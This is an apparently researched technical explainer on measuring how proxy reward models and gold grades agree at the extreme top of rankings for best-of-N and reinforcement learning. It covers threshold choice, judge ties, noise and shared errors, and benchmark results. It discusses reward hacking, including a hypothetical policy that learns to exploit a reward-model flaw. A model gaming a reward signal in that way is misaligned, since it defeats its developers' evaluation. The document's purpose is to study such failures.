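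A low threshold can also hide a defect. The earlier proxy ranks outputs perfectly except that its top 1% are the worst outputs. The outputs in its top 5% have an average gold quantile of 0.79, and 80% of them are in the gold top 5%. The outputs in its top 1% have an average gold quantile of 0.005, and none of them is in the gold top 1%. The tail excess is positive at every threshold below the 98th percentile.

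Comparisons are just as sensitive to the threshold. Garcin and Nicolas used 5,295 days of data to estimate how often large daily gains in foreign stock markets coincided with large gains in the United States. For Austria, the share was 0.13 in the top 1% of days (7 of 53) and 0.24 in the top 2% (25 of 106). For Hong Kong, it was 0.15 at both thresholds. Austria looks less closely tied to the American market than Hong Kong at the 1% threshold but more closely tied at the 2% threshold. The ranking of two reward models could also depend on the threshold.

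No single percentile suits every sample size. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 selection rules and explain that as the sample grows, the number of outputs above the threshold should rise while their share falls. They also suggest keeping at least about 20 outputs above the threshold, which rules out the 99.9th percentile in the example above. One rule they offer as an illustration, keeping the n − n^0.995 highest values, fails the first requirement because the share rises, from 3.4% of 1,000 outputs to 5.6% of 100,000. A rule in Garcin and Nicolas (2026), *Directional Dependence of Extreme Events*, meets it by keeping √(n log n) outputs, or 8.3% of 1,000 and 1.1% of 100,000.

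The measure in that paper is close to what a best-of-N user wants. For graders, it would be the average gold quantile of the outputs above a proxy threshold. If the graders are unrelated and a share v of the n outputs lies above the threshold, the variance of the estimate is about (1/v − 1)/(12n). When the copula is smooth enough, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to v. Balancing variance against bias gives a best v proportional to n^(−1/3). With eight times as many outputs, the best share is therefore half as large, and four times as many outputs lie above the threshold.

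### Stability plots

The traditional method is to try many thresholds and look for a range over which the answer stops changing. For the shape parameter ξ of a generalised Pareto fit, the steps are:

1. Choose a grid of thresholds, for example every percentile from the 80th to the 99th.
2. Estimate ξ at each one, with a confidence interval, and plot the estimates against the threshold.
3. Pick the lowest threshold whose estimate is consistent with the estimates at all higher ones.

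In practice the plots are hard to read. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, simulated 1,000 values for which the curve holds exactly above 1.0. On their plot, any threshold above 0.3 seemed acceptable, and the estimates looked more stable from about 0.8. For 154 flood peaks on the River Nidd in England, the estimate of ξ was near 0.5 at low thresholds and near −0.5 at high ones. If these were a proxy's errors, the first estimate would imply a heavy tail and the second a bounded one.

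A flat stretch in a plot of estimates against the threshold is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighboring estimates use mostly the same outputs. When the Hill estimator is applied to data from an exact power law, the estimates from the top k and top k′ outputs have a correlation of √(k/k′) for k < k′. Estimates from the top 450 and top 500 therefore have a correlation of 0.95 and will usually be close even when both are wrong. Averaging the gold score in separate bands of the proxy ranking, such as the 90th to 95th percentiles and the 95th to 99th, avoids most of this overlap.

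Some methods use several thresholds instead of one. *MOPED* (2025), which detects changes in extremal dependence over time, pools its results over a sequence of values of k. Pooling makes the result less sensitive to any one choice, but it cannot remove a bias that all the thresholds share.

### The plateau-finding algorithm

Frahm and colleagues automated the search for a flat stretch when estimating λ. With n = 5,000, their algorithm works as follows:

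1. Compute the secant estimate for every k, from the single most extreme output to all 5,000.
2. Smooth the series by replacing each value with the average of 2b + 1 neighboring values, where b is 0.005n rounded down. Here b = 25, so each average covers 51 values, or about 1% of the data.
3. Set the plateau length m to √(n − 2b), rounded down, which gives 70.
4. Starting from the most extreme thresholds, find the first run of m smoothed values whose absolute differences from the run's first value add up to at most 2σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the whole smoothed series.
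5. Report the average of that run as λ̂, or 0 if no run qualifies.

The weak point is σ, which sets how much the estimate can vary among the extremes and still count as flat. σ depends on the whole series of thresholds, including some so low that they take in nearly every output. At those thresholds the estimate approaches 1 regardless of the graders' scores, so ordinary outputs affect what counts as flat among the extremes.

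The plateau condition is loose. If χ(u) changes steadily at a rate s per unit of u, the differences within a run add up to about s·m²/(2n). Since m² is close to n, this is about s/2 at any sample size, so the run qualifies as a plateau if s is below about 4σ. For the normal pair with ρ = 0.8, σ is about 0.15, so a run can qualify while χ(u) is still changing by 0.06 for every 10% of the outputs. Without sampling noise, the algorithm would stop near the 77th percentile and report a λ of about 0.67, although the true value is 0. With noise, it can stop earlier, wherever chance fluctuations cancel the decline.

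False plateaus like this account for the high secant estimates that Frahm and colleagues got from data with λ = 0. These plateaus appear because decoupling can be extremely gradual. For the normal pair, χ(u) falls by only about 0.006 between the 99th and 99.1st percentiles, a tenth of the standard error with 5,000 outputs, so any narrow range of thresholds looks flat. A decline is easier to see when each threshold keeps a tenth as many outputs as the last. In the simulated example, the drop from 0.56 in the top 10% to 0.38 in the top 1% is about three standard errors.

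### The minimum-error rule

Garcin and Nicolas instead choose the threshold that minimizes the estimated mean squared error of λ̂, which combines variance and squared bias. Both depend on the unknown copula, so they approximate its upper tail with a Gumbel copula:

1. At a candidate threshold, fit a Gumbel copula to the outputs in the upper tail, using a likelihood that records the others only as not extreme.
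2. Put the fitted copula into the error formula to estimate the error of the secant estimate at that threshold.
3. Repeat for every candidate and choose the threshold with the smallest estimated error.
4. Report the secant estimate at that threshold.

The copula fitted at the chosen threshold may imply that a different threshold would have a smaller error. In their two-step version, they therefore choose a threshold that has the smallest error under the copula fitted at that same threshold, or the closest match if there is no exact one.

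In Garcin and Nicolas's simulations with clear tail dependence, both versions did about as well as the plateau-finding algorithm, without its extra smoothing. The rule again has trouble when λ is 0, because a Gumbel fit then implies permanent coupling if any correlation is left. As a result, the rule underestimates the bias of a low threshold and chooses one too often. Like Frahm and colleagues, they recommend testing for tail dependence first.

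### Including the choice of threshold in the interval

Most confidence intervals assume the threshold was fixed in advance. If it was chosen using the data, a new sample would probably have led to a different threshold and a different estimate, and the usual interval doesn't account for this variation.

Murphy and colleagues measured how threshold choice affects generalised Pareto fits. Their automatic rule draws 100 bootstrap samples from the excesses above each candidate threshold and fits a curve to each sample. It then compares the fitted quantiles with the sample quantiles at 500 evenly spaced probabilities and selects the threshold with the smallest average absolute difference. This difference is larger when the threshold is too low, because the curve fits badly, and when it is too high, because a fit to few excesses is noisy. In four simulated cases with a known correct threshold,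 the rule's typical error was 1.2 to 7.7 times smaller than that of one leading automatic method and up to 11 times smaller than that of another.

To make the interval reflect the uncertainty from choosing a threshold, they resample the whole data set 200 times and choose a new threshold each time. From each of the 200 fits, they simulate another 200 sets of excesses and refit the curve. The spread of the resulting 40,000 estimates gives the interval. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value of a high quantile. The first data set is the one whose tail follows the curve exactly above 1.0.

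| Quantile exceeded on average once in | Exact tail, n = 1,000: threshold fixed | Exact tail: threshold reselected | Normal data, n = 2,000: threshold fixed | Normal data: threshold reselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n draws | 83% | 95% | 75% | 87% |
| 10n draws | 80% | 95% | 62% | 81% |
| 100n draws | 79% | 94% | 51% | 76% |

The improved intervals were about half to two thirds wider on average. This brought coverage close to 95% when the curve was correct, but not for normal data, because the approximation is biased at every threshold that a sample of realistic size can support. If a developer draws 2,000 normally distributed proxy scores and extrapolates to the level that one score in 200,000 exceeds, the original interval would contain the true value only about half the time, and the wider one about three quarters of the time.

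Murphy and colleagues' method applies to a single column of scores, but the same idea works for λ. The developer resamples whole prompts, reruns the threshold rule on each resample, and records the estimate. The resulting interval includes the uncertainty from choosing a threshold, but it does not correct the error if the rule finds a false plateau in every resample.

### From a threshold to a best-of-N budget

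For best-of-N, the useful thresholds depend on N. The value of one more sample depends most on the calibration curve near quantile N/(N + 1). Turning this around, Gui and colleagues note that a feature at quantile u has its greatest influence at

N = u/(1 − u).

The table adds the KL divergence that the best-of-N formula gives for each N.

| Threshold u | Share above it | N = u/(1 − u) | KL, nats |
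|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25% | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.875 | 12.5% | 7 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 99 | 3.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 999 | 5.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 9,999 | 8.2 |

These values of N are the number of samples already drawn, so the top 12.5% is most relevant to the eighth sample and the top 1% to the hundredth. A finding about the top 12.5% is of little use for judging best-of-100, which returns an output from below that range only about twice in a million attempts.

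The correspondence is loose because the winner's quantile varies. For N = 100, it falls between the 96th and 99.97th percentiles 95% of the time, so a developer who plans to use best-of-100 should examine that whole range, as far as the data allow, and not only the 99th percentile.

KL values can make distant thresholds seem close. Under the best-of-N formula, 20 nats corresponds to an N of about 1.3 billion. To get even 20 outputs above the matching threshold, a developer would need to score about 26 billion. All thresholds set by sampling are far lower than this.

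A model trained by reinforcement learning to a KL of 20 nats has not necessarily reached the same part of the ranking as best-of-1.3-billion, which has about the same KL. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-N searches close to the starting model, so its KL grows only with log N. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may have nothing to do with reward and raise the KL without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can also alter a model's behavior a great deal while barely raising the KL.

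They found the two methods more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score than the other method to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. A developer can roughly match a trained model to a threshold by finding where its average proxy score falls in a pool of the starting model's outputs. If the average is above every score in the pool, no threshold in the pool is relevant. Even if it falls within the pool, the trained model may reach that score with different kinds of answers, whose quality the pool does not measure.

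### Choosing the threshold before seeing the results

A developer can use the intended N to choose a threshold, or a range of thresholds, before looking at any gold scores. Reporting the estimate at every threshold in the range then lets readers see whether the finding depends on one of them. Plotting the whole best-of-N curve avoids an explicit threshold, but the largest N in the plot acts as an implicit one. A study that stops at N = 64 will provide little evidence about defects far above the 98th percentile.

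Choosing a threshold after seeing the results raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the true tail excess is 0 at five thresholds, each with half as many outputs above it as the one before. A developer who tests each threshold for a negative excess at the 5% level and reports the worst result will find a "significant" decline roughly 15% of the time. This is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because the groups of outputs above the thresholds overlap.

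The same problem affects the peak of a best-of-N curve. Gui and colleagues simulated proxies with Laplace errors, for which they had proved that more samples never reduce average quality. When quality was uniformly distributed, the measured curve still peaked before the largest N in five of six simulations, each based on 20,000 candidate pools. Using simultaneous intervals, which allow for the peak being anywhere on the curve, they correctly classified none of these five curves as declining. A developer can build the same kind of interval for a set of thresholds, or choose the threshold on half of the prompts and estimate the tail excess on the other half.

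Gui and colleagues also checked how much their results on real reward models depended on the width of the tail. They had 32 answers per prompt and 65 combinations of a reward model and a task. Their main measure was the tail excess of the top 4 answers, and they repeated it with the top 2 and the top 8:

| Answers in the tail | N it mainly reflects | Combinations with a negative tail excess | Tail excess of Eurus-RM-7B on code |
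|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 of 32 | About 16 | 7 | Negative |
| Top 4 of 32 | About 8 | 6 | −0.014 |
| Top 8 of 32 | About 4 | 5 | +0.003 |

On a set of programming problems, the eight answers ranked highest by Eurus-RM-7B, an open reward model, were correct slightly more often than average, but the top four were correct 1.4 percentage points less often than average. This implies that the answers ranked fifth to eighth were correct about 2 points more often than average, so averaging over all eight hides the problem at the very top. The problem mattered for selection, because this model's best-of-N accuracy was 5.9 points lower at N = 32 than at N = 2. The additional negative result with the top 2 came from a set of graduate-level science questions.

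Neither sign is firm evidence by itself. If the tail excess has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the roughly 500 prompts, its standard error is 0.011, so −0.014 and +0.003 are both compatible with zero.

The overall pattern changed much less with the threshold than the individual signs did. Gui and colleagues tested how well the tail excess identified cases where limiting N would help on held-out prompts. The probability that it ranked such a case above one where a limit would not clearly help was 0.97 with the top 2 and 0.98 with both the top 4 and the top 8. Using the data to choose among the three widths almost always selected the top 2 and did not improve the predictions.

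Whatever the threshold, the size of the pool limits how far the measurement can go. With 32 answers per prompt, the best-of-N curve ends at N = 32, or 2.5 nats, and with 256 it ends at 4.5 nats. A curve that is still rising at that point could fall at a larger N.

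## How do ties, noisy gold grades and pooled prompts distort the estimate?

The data can make an estimate wrong even when the threshold is well chosen. The methods above need a gold score that distinguishes between the best outputs, gold errors that are independent of the proxy's errors, comparisons among answers to the same prompt, and outputs from the model that the developer plans to optimize. Real data sets often lack at least one of these.

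### Tied grades and tied scores

If 20% of outputs receive the top gold grade, the gold 99th percentile doesn't exist and λ is undefined. For a proxy whose top 1% all have that grade, the value that software returns depends entirely on its rule for ties:

| Rule for tied outputs | Gold quantile of top-graded outputs | χ(0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 0.90 for all of them | 0 |
| Random order | Spread evenly from 0.80 to 1 | 0.05 |
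| Highest rank in the tie | Almost 1 for all of them | 1 |

When ties come only from rounding, ranking tied values in random order can work well. *An overview of nonparametric tests of extreme-value dependence* (2014) simulated data from a Gumbel copula and gave them the same ties as a set of 1,466 insurance claims. A test that should wrongly reject extreme-value dependence 5% of the time did so 4.7% of the time with random order and 10.7% with average ranks. For a second test, the rates were 5% and 45%. But the same chapter describes an earlier experiment that sorted each variable into five or ten bins, much like grades from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and there both remedies failed badly.

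Other papers don't agree on one rule for ties. *Some copula inference procedures adapted to the presence of ties* (2016) recommends average ranks for the CFG estimator, as part of a test that uses a special bootstrap to account for ties. *Copula Modeling for Data with Ties* (2016) found that the error from both rules grows with the share of ties, fastest for Gumbel data. It proposes treating tied values as censored instead. None of these methods can recover an ordering that the grader never made, so the calibration curve Q(u) remains the better choice for coarse gold grades.

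Ties in the proxy score are easier to handle, because best-of-N has to break them too. If it breaks them at random, replacing each tied output's gold score with the average for its tied block gives the exact expected gold score. Suppose outputs G and H in the first invented pool, with gold scores of 7.4 and 4.2, had tied on the proxy. Both would count as 5.8, so best-of-8 would score 5.8 instead of 4.2. The top-2 mean would still be 5.8, because both tied outputs are in the top two.

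Only ties that cross the edge of the tail can change the tail excess. In the benchmark data that Gui and colleagues used, the median combination of reward model and task had at least one tie in 73.2% of prompts, but a tie between the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers in only 7.0%. The six negative tail excesses stayed negative under two fixed and 200 random ways of ordering tied answers.

Language models that write their scores as numbers produce many more ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 gave only about 20 distinct scores, and 66.5% of answer pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the gold labels. At least two answers shared the highest score in 99% of prompts, and best-of-4 selection achieved only 21.0% of the gain from perfect selection.

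Direct comparisons recovered some of the missing information from the same judge. In best-of-2 selection, when GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a stricter best-of-4 test with a fixed budget, direct comparisons did worse than separate scores.

Ties at the top also limit the effect of a larger N. If 10% of outputs share the highest proxy score, best-of-30 returns one of them 96% of the time, so drawing more than 30 samples hardly changes the result. The data contain no information about proxy quantiles above 0.90.

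### Noise in the gold grade

Let R now be true quality and G = R + e the recorded grade, where the noise e is independent of both quality and the proxy score. The grade's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from quality:

r = Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(e)).

Noise that is unrelated to S leaves the covariance alone, so Cov(S, G) = Cov(S, R). It does increase the standard deviation of the grade, by a factor of 1/√r. The measured correlation is therefore

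corr(S, G) = ρ · √r,

where ρ is the correlation between proxy score and true quality.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models score the same answers 50 times and found reliabilities of 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. If quality and all errors are normal, gold grades this noisy would change the tail measures as follows:

| Reliability of gold grade | χ(0.99), perfect proxy | χ(0.99), proxy with ρ = 0.8 | η, perfect proxy | η, proxy with ρ = 0.8 |
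|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With the noisier grader, a perfect proxy looks worse than a proxy with ρ = 0.8 does with exact grades. Any amount of normal noise also lowers a perfect proxy's λ from 1 to 0, because the two scores become a normal pair with a correlation below 1.

The calibration curve does not have this problem. Noise that averages zero at every proxy quantile cancels out of Q(u), so the tail excess and the best-of-N curve become less precise but not biased. Pass/fail grades need slightly more care. If a share f of wrong answers pass and a share m of correct answers fail, the measured curve is

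f + (1 − f − m) · Q(u).

With error rates f = 0.05 and m = 0.10, every rise or fall in the curve shrinks by 15%, but none changes direction. This holds only if both rates are constant across the proxy ranking.

Averaging several grades for each output reduces the noise, and three independent grades would raise a reliability of 0.58 to about 0.8. This matters most for the best output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times with the same judge. The top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, was the same all three times for only 41% of the tables. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a chat benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

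The classical alternative, Spearman's 1904 correction, divides the measured correlation by √r, but it can fail badly when reliability is low. *Measured or Real?* (2026) corrected the correlation between two scores of training images for noise in both scores, and got impossible values above 1 in 70 of 100 image classes. χ(u) has no matching correction unless one assumes a copula. A developer could convert a corrected correlation into χ(0.99) by assuming normality, but that assumption would determine how the scores are related in the tail, which is what the developer is trying to estimate.

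Human grades can be noisy too. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimated a reliability of only 0.093 for workers' average ratings by occupation. With that reliability, even an error-free score would correlate with the ratings at about 0.30 at most.

Repeated grading can show that a panel is consistent, but not that it measures the intended quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one model judge with two panels of people who had rated the same summaries. Both panels were reliable (0.79 and 0.83), yet the judge looked strongly validated against one and uncorrelated with the other.

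### Errors that both graders share

If the gold grader is also a language model, it may like the same bad answers as the proxy. Shared errors make coupling look stronger than it is. Write

S = R + C + A and G = R + C + B,

where C is the shared error and A and B are separate errors. Suppose all four are independent and normal, R and C have variance 1, and A and B have variance 0.25. The two graders then have a correlation of 0.89, but the proxy's correlation with true quality is only 0.67. The measured χ(0.99) is 0.52, compared with a true value of 0.24.

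The calibration curve is wrong here too. Each extra point of proxy score comes with 0.89 points of gold grade but only 0.44 points of quality, so best-of-N appears to gain twice as much as it does. The distortion is worse if the shared error C has a power-law tail and everything else is normal. The measured λ is then 1, which indicates perfect coupling, even though proxy and quality are completely decoupled and the average quality of the highest-scoring outputs returns to its overall mean.

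Recent measurements suggest that model judges share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two answers was better and measured how correlated their mistakes were. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten open-weight judges and 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those three were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

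Different judges' errors also seem to coincide where a proxy is most confident, which is the part of the ranking that matters for best-of-N. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, against 50.3% expected if errors were independent. On ratings of assistant replies, judges also agreed with one another much more than with human labels (0.66 versus 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). This gap is weaker evidence of shared errors, because noisy human labels could also produce it.

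Choosing a gold grader from another company may not help much. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher error correlation among models from the same developer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower error correlation can have little effect. If two graders wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation c, they both accept a share

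p₁p₂ + c · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two graders each wrongly accept 20% of cases, both do so in 4% of cases when their errors are independent, 9.8% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. In tests of classifiers that read models' internal activations, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The graders' individual accuracy varied too much for the choice of family to matter.

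A less capable grader can have more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges, but the open-weight judges were right just 66% of the time. A different kind of check, such as unit tests or human grading, is better where one is available. People need to grade only a random sample of the outputs that both models score highly. The share of bad answers in that sample directly measures the models' shared error at the top.

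### Pooling easy and hard prompts

Both graders tend to give higher scores to answers on easy prompts. If a developer ranks all answers together, the most extreme ones on both scores may simply be the answers to the easiest prompt. Here are two invented prompts with four answers each:

| Prompt | Proxy scores | Gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| Hard | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

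In the pooled data, the same four answers make up the top half on both scores, so χ(0.5) is 1, and Spearman's correlation is 0.52. Within each prompt, χ(0.5) is 0 and the correlation is −1, so best-of-4 returns the worst answer to each prompt. With more prompts, the problem moves further into the tail. If one prompt in 100 is much easier than the rest, its answers fill the top 1% on both scores, and the pooled χ(0.99) is 1 even if the two scores are unrelated within every prompt.

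Ranking outputs within each prompt, as in the earlier estimates, avoids this. Landesberg's data show how much it can matter. The judge's correlation with the gold labels was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the gold labels. Within-prompt agreement therefore contributed only

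0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

of the overall 0.47. The rest came from agreement about which prompts had better answers, which is no use for choosing among answers to one prompt. The overall correlation was also higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges in a smaller comparison.

Pooling prompts also makes the gold grades look more reliable than they are within a prompt. Suppose noise accounts for 10% of the variance in gold grades, so their reliability over all answers is 0.90. If 81% of the variance lies between prompts and each prompt has a large pool of answers, nearly all the noise is in the other 19%. Reliability within prompts is then only (19 − 10)/19, or about 0.47.

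Ranking answers within each prompt doesn't remove the differences between prompts. A prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong has a tail excess of 0. If 60% of prompts are like this and the rest have a tail excess of −0.10, the average is −0.04. Gui and colleagues also point out that the average calibration curve can have several turning points if the curves for easy prompts peak early and those for hard prompts peak late. Separate curves for easy and hard prompts would show this.

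### Which model wrote the outputs

Even with good grades and within-prompt ranks, a tail estimate depends on both the reward model and the language model that wrote the answers. The tail excess of −0.014 for Eurus-RM-7B on programming problems averages over programs by four language models. Gui and colleagues found +0.130 for programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −0.127 for programs by Claude-3-Haiku. Accuracy fell between its best N and N = 32 by 1.1 percentage points for Llama's programs and 17.8 points for Claude's. For the other five reward models with negative tail excesses on this task, the sign also changed depending on which language model wrote the programs.

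Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the 507 problems were divided evenly among the four models in the benchmark, each estimate uses about 127 problems. With the standard deviation of 0.25 assumed earlier, the difference of 0.257 is about eight standard errors. Such a split would also mean that the two models answered different problems, which may explain part of the difference. It may also arise because a weaker model makes more obvious mistakes, which a reward model can easily rank low.

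By contrast, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on answers by the language model being optimized. For best-of-N, accuracy on that model's own answers had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the final result, against 0.70 for answers by another model, Vicuna-7B. For reinforcement learning, the model's own answers gave the highest correlation of the four single-model test sets, at 0.65. But these correlations used accuracy over the whole ranking, which can be similar for two sets of answers even when their tails differ.

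The gold-score ranking of the test answers mattered more. Comparisons between middling and poor answers best predicted the results of best-of-N. Comparisons between top and middling answers best predicted the results of reinforcement learning, which pushed answers further up the gold ranking.

Mixing answers from several models can also make proxy reward and true quality look more closely coupled than they are, even when all the answers are to the same prompt. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original answers.

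Reinforcement learning changes the model that produces the outputs. This would not matter in the ideal case where training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its proxy score. Two answers to the same prompt with equal scores would keep the same relative odds, so the starting model's calibration curve would still give the right average quality at each score.

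Actual training need not reach that optimum. Suppose that, at some high proxy score, 99% of the starting model's answers are good, with an average gold score of 0.9, and 1% exploit a flaw in the reward model and have a gold score of 0.2. The calibration curve is then 0.89 at that score. If the exploit is easier to learn and repeat, training may raise its share to 90%. This lowers the average gold score at the same proxy score to 0.27 and adds only 3.8 nats to the KL divergence among those answers. Best-of-N could not cause this, because it treats answers with equal scores alike. A developer has to sample and grade new answers from the model during training to measure its tail.

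## What have measurements on real reward models found?

A limited literature search found no study that estimates λ or η from paired proxy and gold scores, though one may exist. Researchers have instead measured the tail of the proxy scores alone, the correctness of the highest-ranked answers, the spread of scores among correct and wrong answers, and how quality changes during training. In much of this work the gold score is pass or fail, which rules out estimating λ.

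Coste and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues gave continuous gold scores to thousands of answers per prompt, which should be enough to estimate χ(0.99). Their gold graders are also reward models, so the estimate would count any errors they share with the proxy as coupling.

### The tail of the proxy scores alone

In an early measurement, Kwa and colleagues examined proxy scores without a gold grader. They tested two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (word fragments). Starling also scored 16,000 short texts that Llama-7B-chat had continued from five random tokens.

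The evidence about the tails came mainly from quantile plots and Hill plots. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. If the tail of Starling's scores on those texts were a power law, the Hill estimate should have settled on a value, but it never did. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, but the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over only part of the plot and fluctuated elsewhere.

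A Hill estimate of 0.20 corresponds to a power law with index 5, which is a heavy tail, but light-tailed scores can produce a similar estimate. Kwa and colleagues called this case ambiguous and concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails. They gave more weight to the chat model's texts, because nobody optimizes a model that writes random tokens. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores and found none high enough to change their conclusion.

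Kwa and colleagues then inferred that the errors are probably light-tailed as well. This is reasonable if error is independent of quality, because a heavy upper tail in the error would then give the proxy scores a heavy upper tail too. If the two are dependent, as they suspect, extreme errors and extreme quality could partly cancel. The sample also limits how far up the tail they could see, since the top 1% of 16,000 texts is 160 scores. A generalised Pareto fit to those scores would have a standard error of about 0.08 for ξ.

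Even a perfect estimate of the proxy's tail wouldn't show whether the highest-scoring answers are good. When Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on programming problems, Starling-7B-alpha's top-ranked programs were the worst of all, correct 15.7 percentage points less often than its average program. Its scores on programs may be distributed differently from its scores on short texts, but a light tail would not have ruled out this failure, because normally distributed errors with a wider spread for bad answers are enough to cause it.

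### The top four of 32 answers

Gui and colleagues took their data from PPE, a public benchmark released in 2024. It includes five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, broad exam questions, short Python programs and instructions with checkable requirements. Each task has about 500 prompts, with 32 answers to each prompt. Four language models wrote the answers, and the gold score is correctness. The 13 reward models range from 1.8 billion to 340 billion parameters.

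Of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, six had a negative tail excess for the top four answers, all on the Python programs. In the table, rank accuracy is how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one to the same prompt, and the last column is how much accuracy falls from the best N to N = 32.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, percentage points | Best N | Loss by N = 32, percentage points |
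|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B shows the classic rise and fall in accuracy with statistical support, with a loss of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). For the last four models, accuracy is highest at N = 1, so any selection lowers it. Their rank accuracy is below 0.5, so they usually score the wrong program higher. With Starling, a developer would have done better to keep the lower-scoring of two programs.

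These four failures therefore occur across the whole ranking, not just at the top. A developer could have found them by comparing pairs of ordinary answers, without any method for extremes. Even the other two models are barely better than chance on average. The benchmark contains no clear case of a proxy that orders most answers well and fails only at the top, which is the defect tail measures are meant to catch.

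Larger reward models did not always avoid negative tail excess. The larger versions of Starling (34 billion parameters) and InternLM2 (20 billion) had none, but Nemotron, the largest model in the study, had some.

Gui and colleagues also compared the wrong programs in the top four with other wrong programs. The typical top-ranked wrong program was about 13% longer and slightly more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and document it. It was 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code and 13 points less likely to include examples or tests. The top-ranked wrong programs seem more polished, which fits a reward model that responds to presentation. But the comparison is only descriptive, and the results from the six reward models aren't independent because all six ranked the same pool of programs.

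To check the method, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude grader that rewards verbosity. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the measure can detect failures outside programming when they are large enough.

The evidence that failures are concentrated in code comes from one set of 507 problems. Six of 13 reward models failed there, compared with none of 52 combinations elsewhere, a difference too large for chance alone to explain. It could still reflect a peculiarity of these problems or of the four models that wrote the programs, since the sign of the tail excess changed depending on which model wrote them. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about how often current reward models fail.

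### Tail excess compared with rank accuracy

The same data can be used to test whether a tail measure finds more failures than an average one. For each combination, Gui and colleagues split the prompts into two halves. They computed each measure on one half, used that half to choose a limit on N, and checked whether the limit clearly raised accuracy on the other half. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests in total. The limit clearly helped in nine, eight on code and one on the science questions.

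They scored each measure by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a case where the limit clearly helped as riskier than a case where it didn't. A useless measure has an AUC of 0.5. They also computed average precision, which is high when a measure puts the few cases where the limit clearly helped at the top of its list. Random guessing would have an average precision of about 0.07 here.

| Measure | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
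|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) |
| Spread of the top proxy scores | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) |

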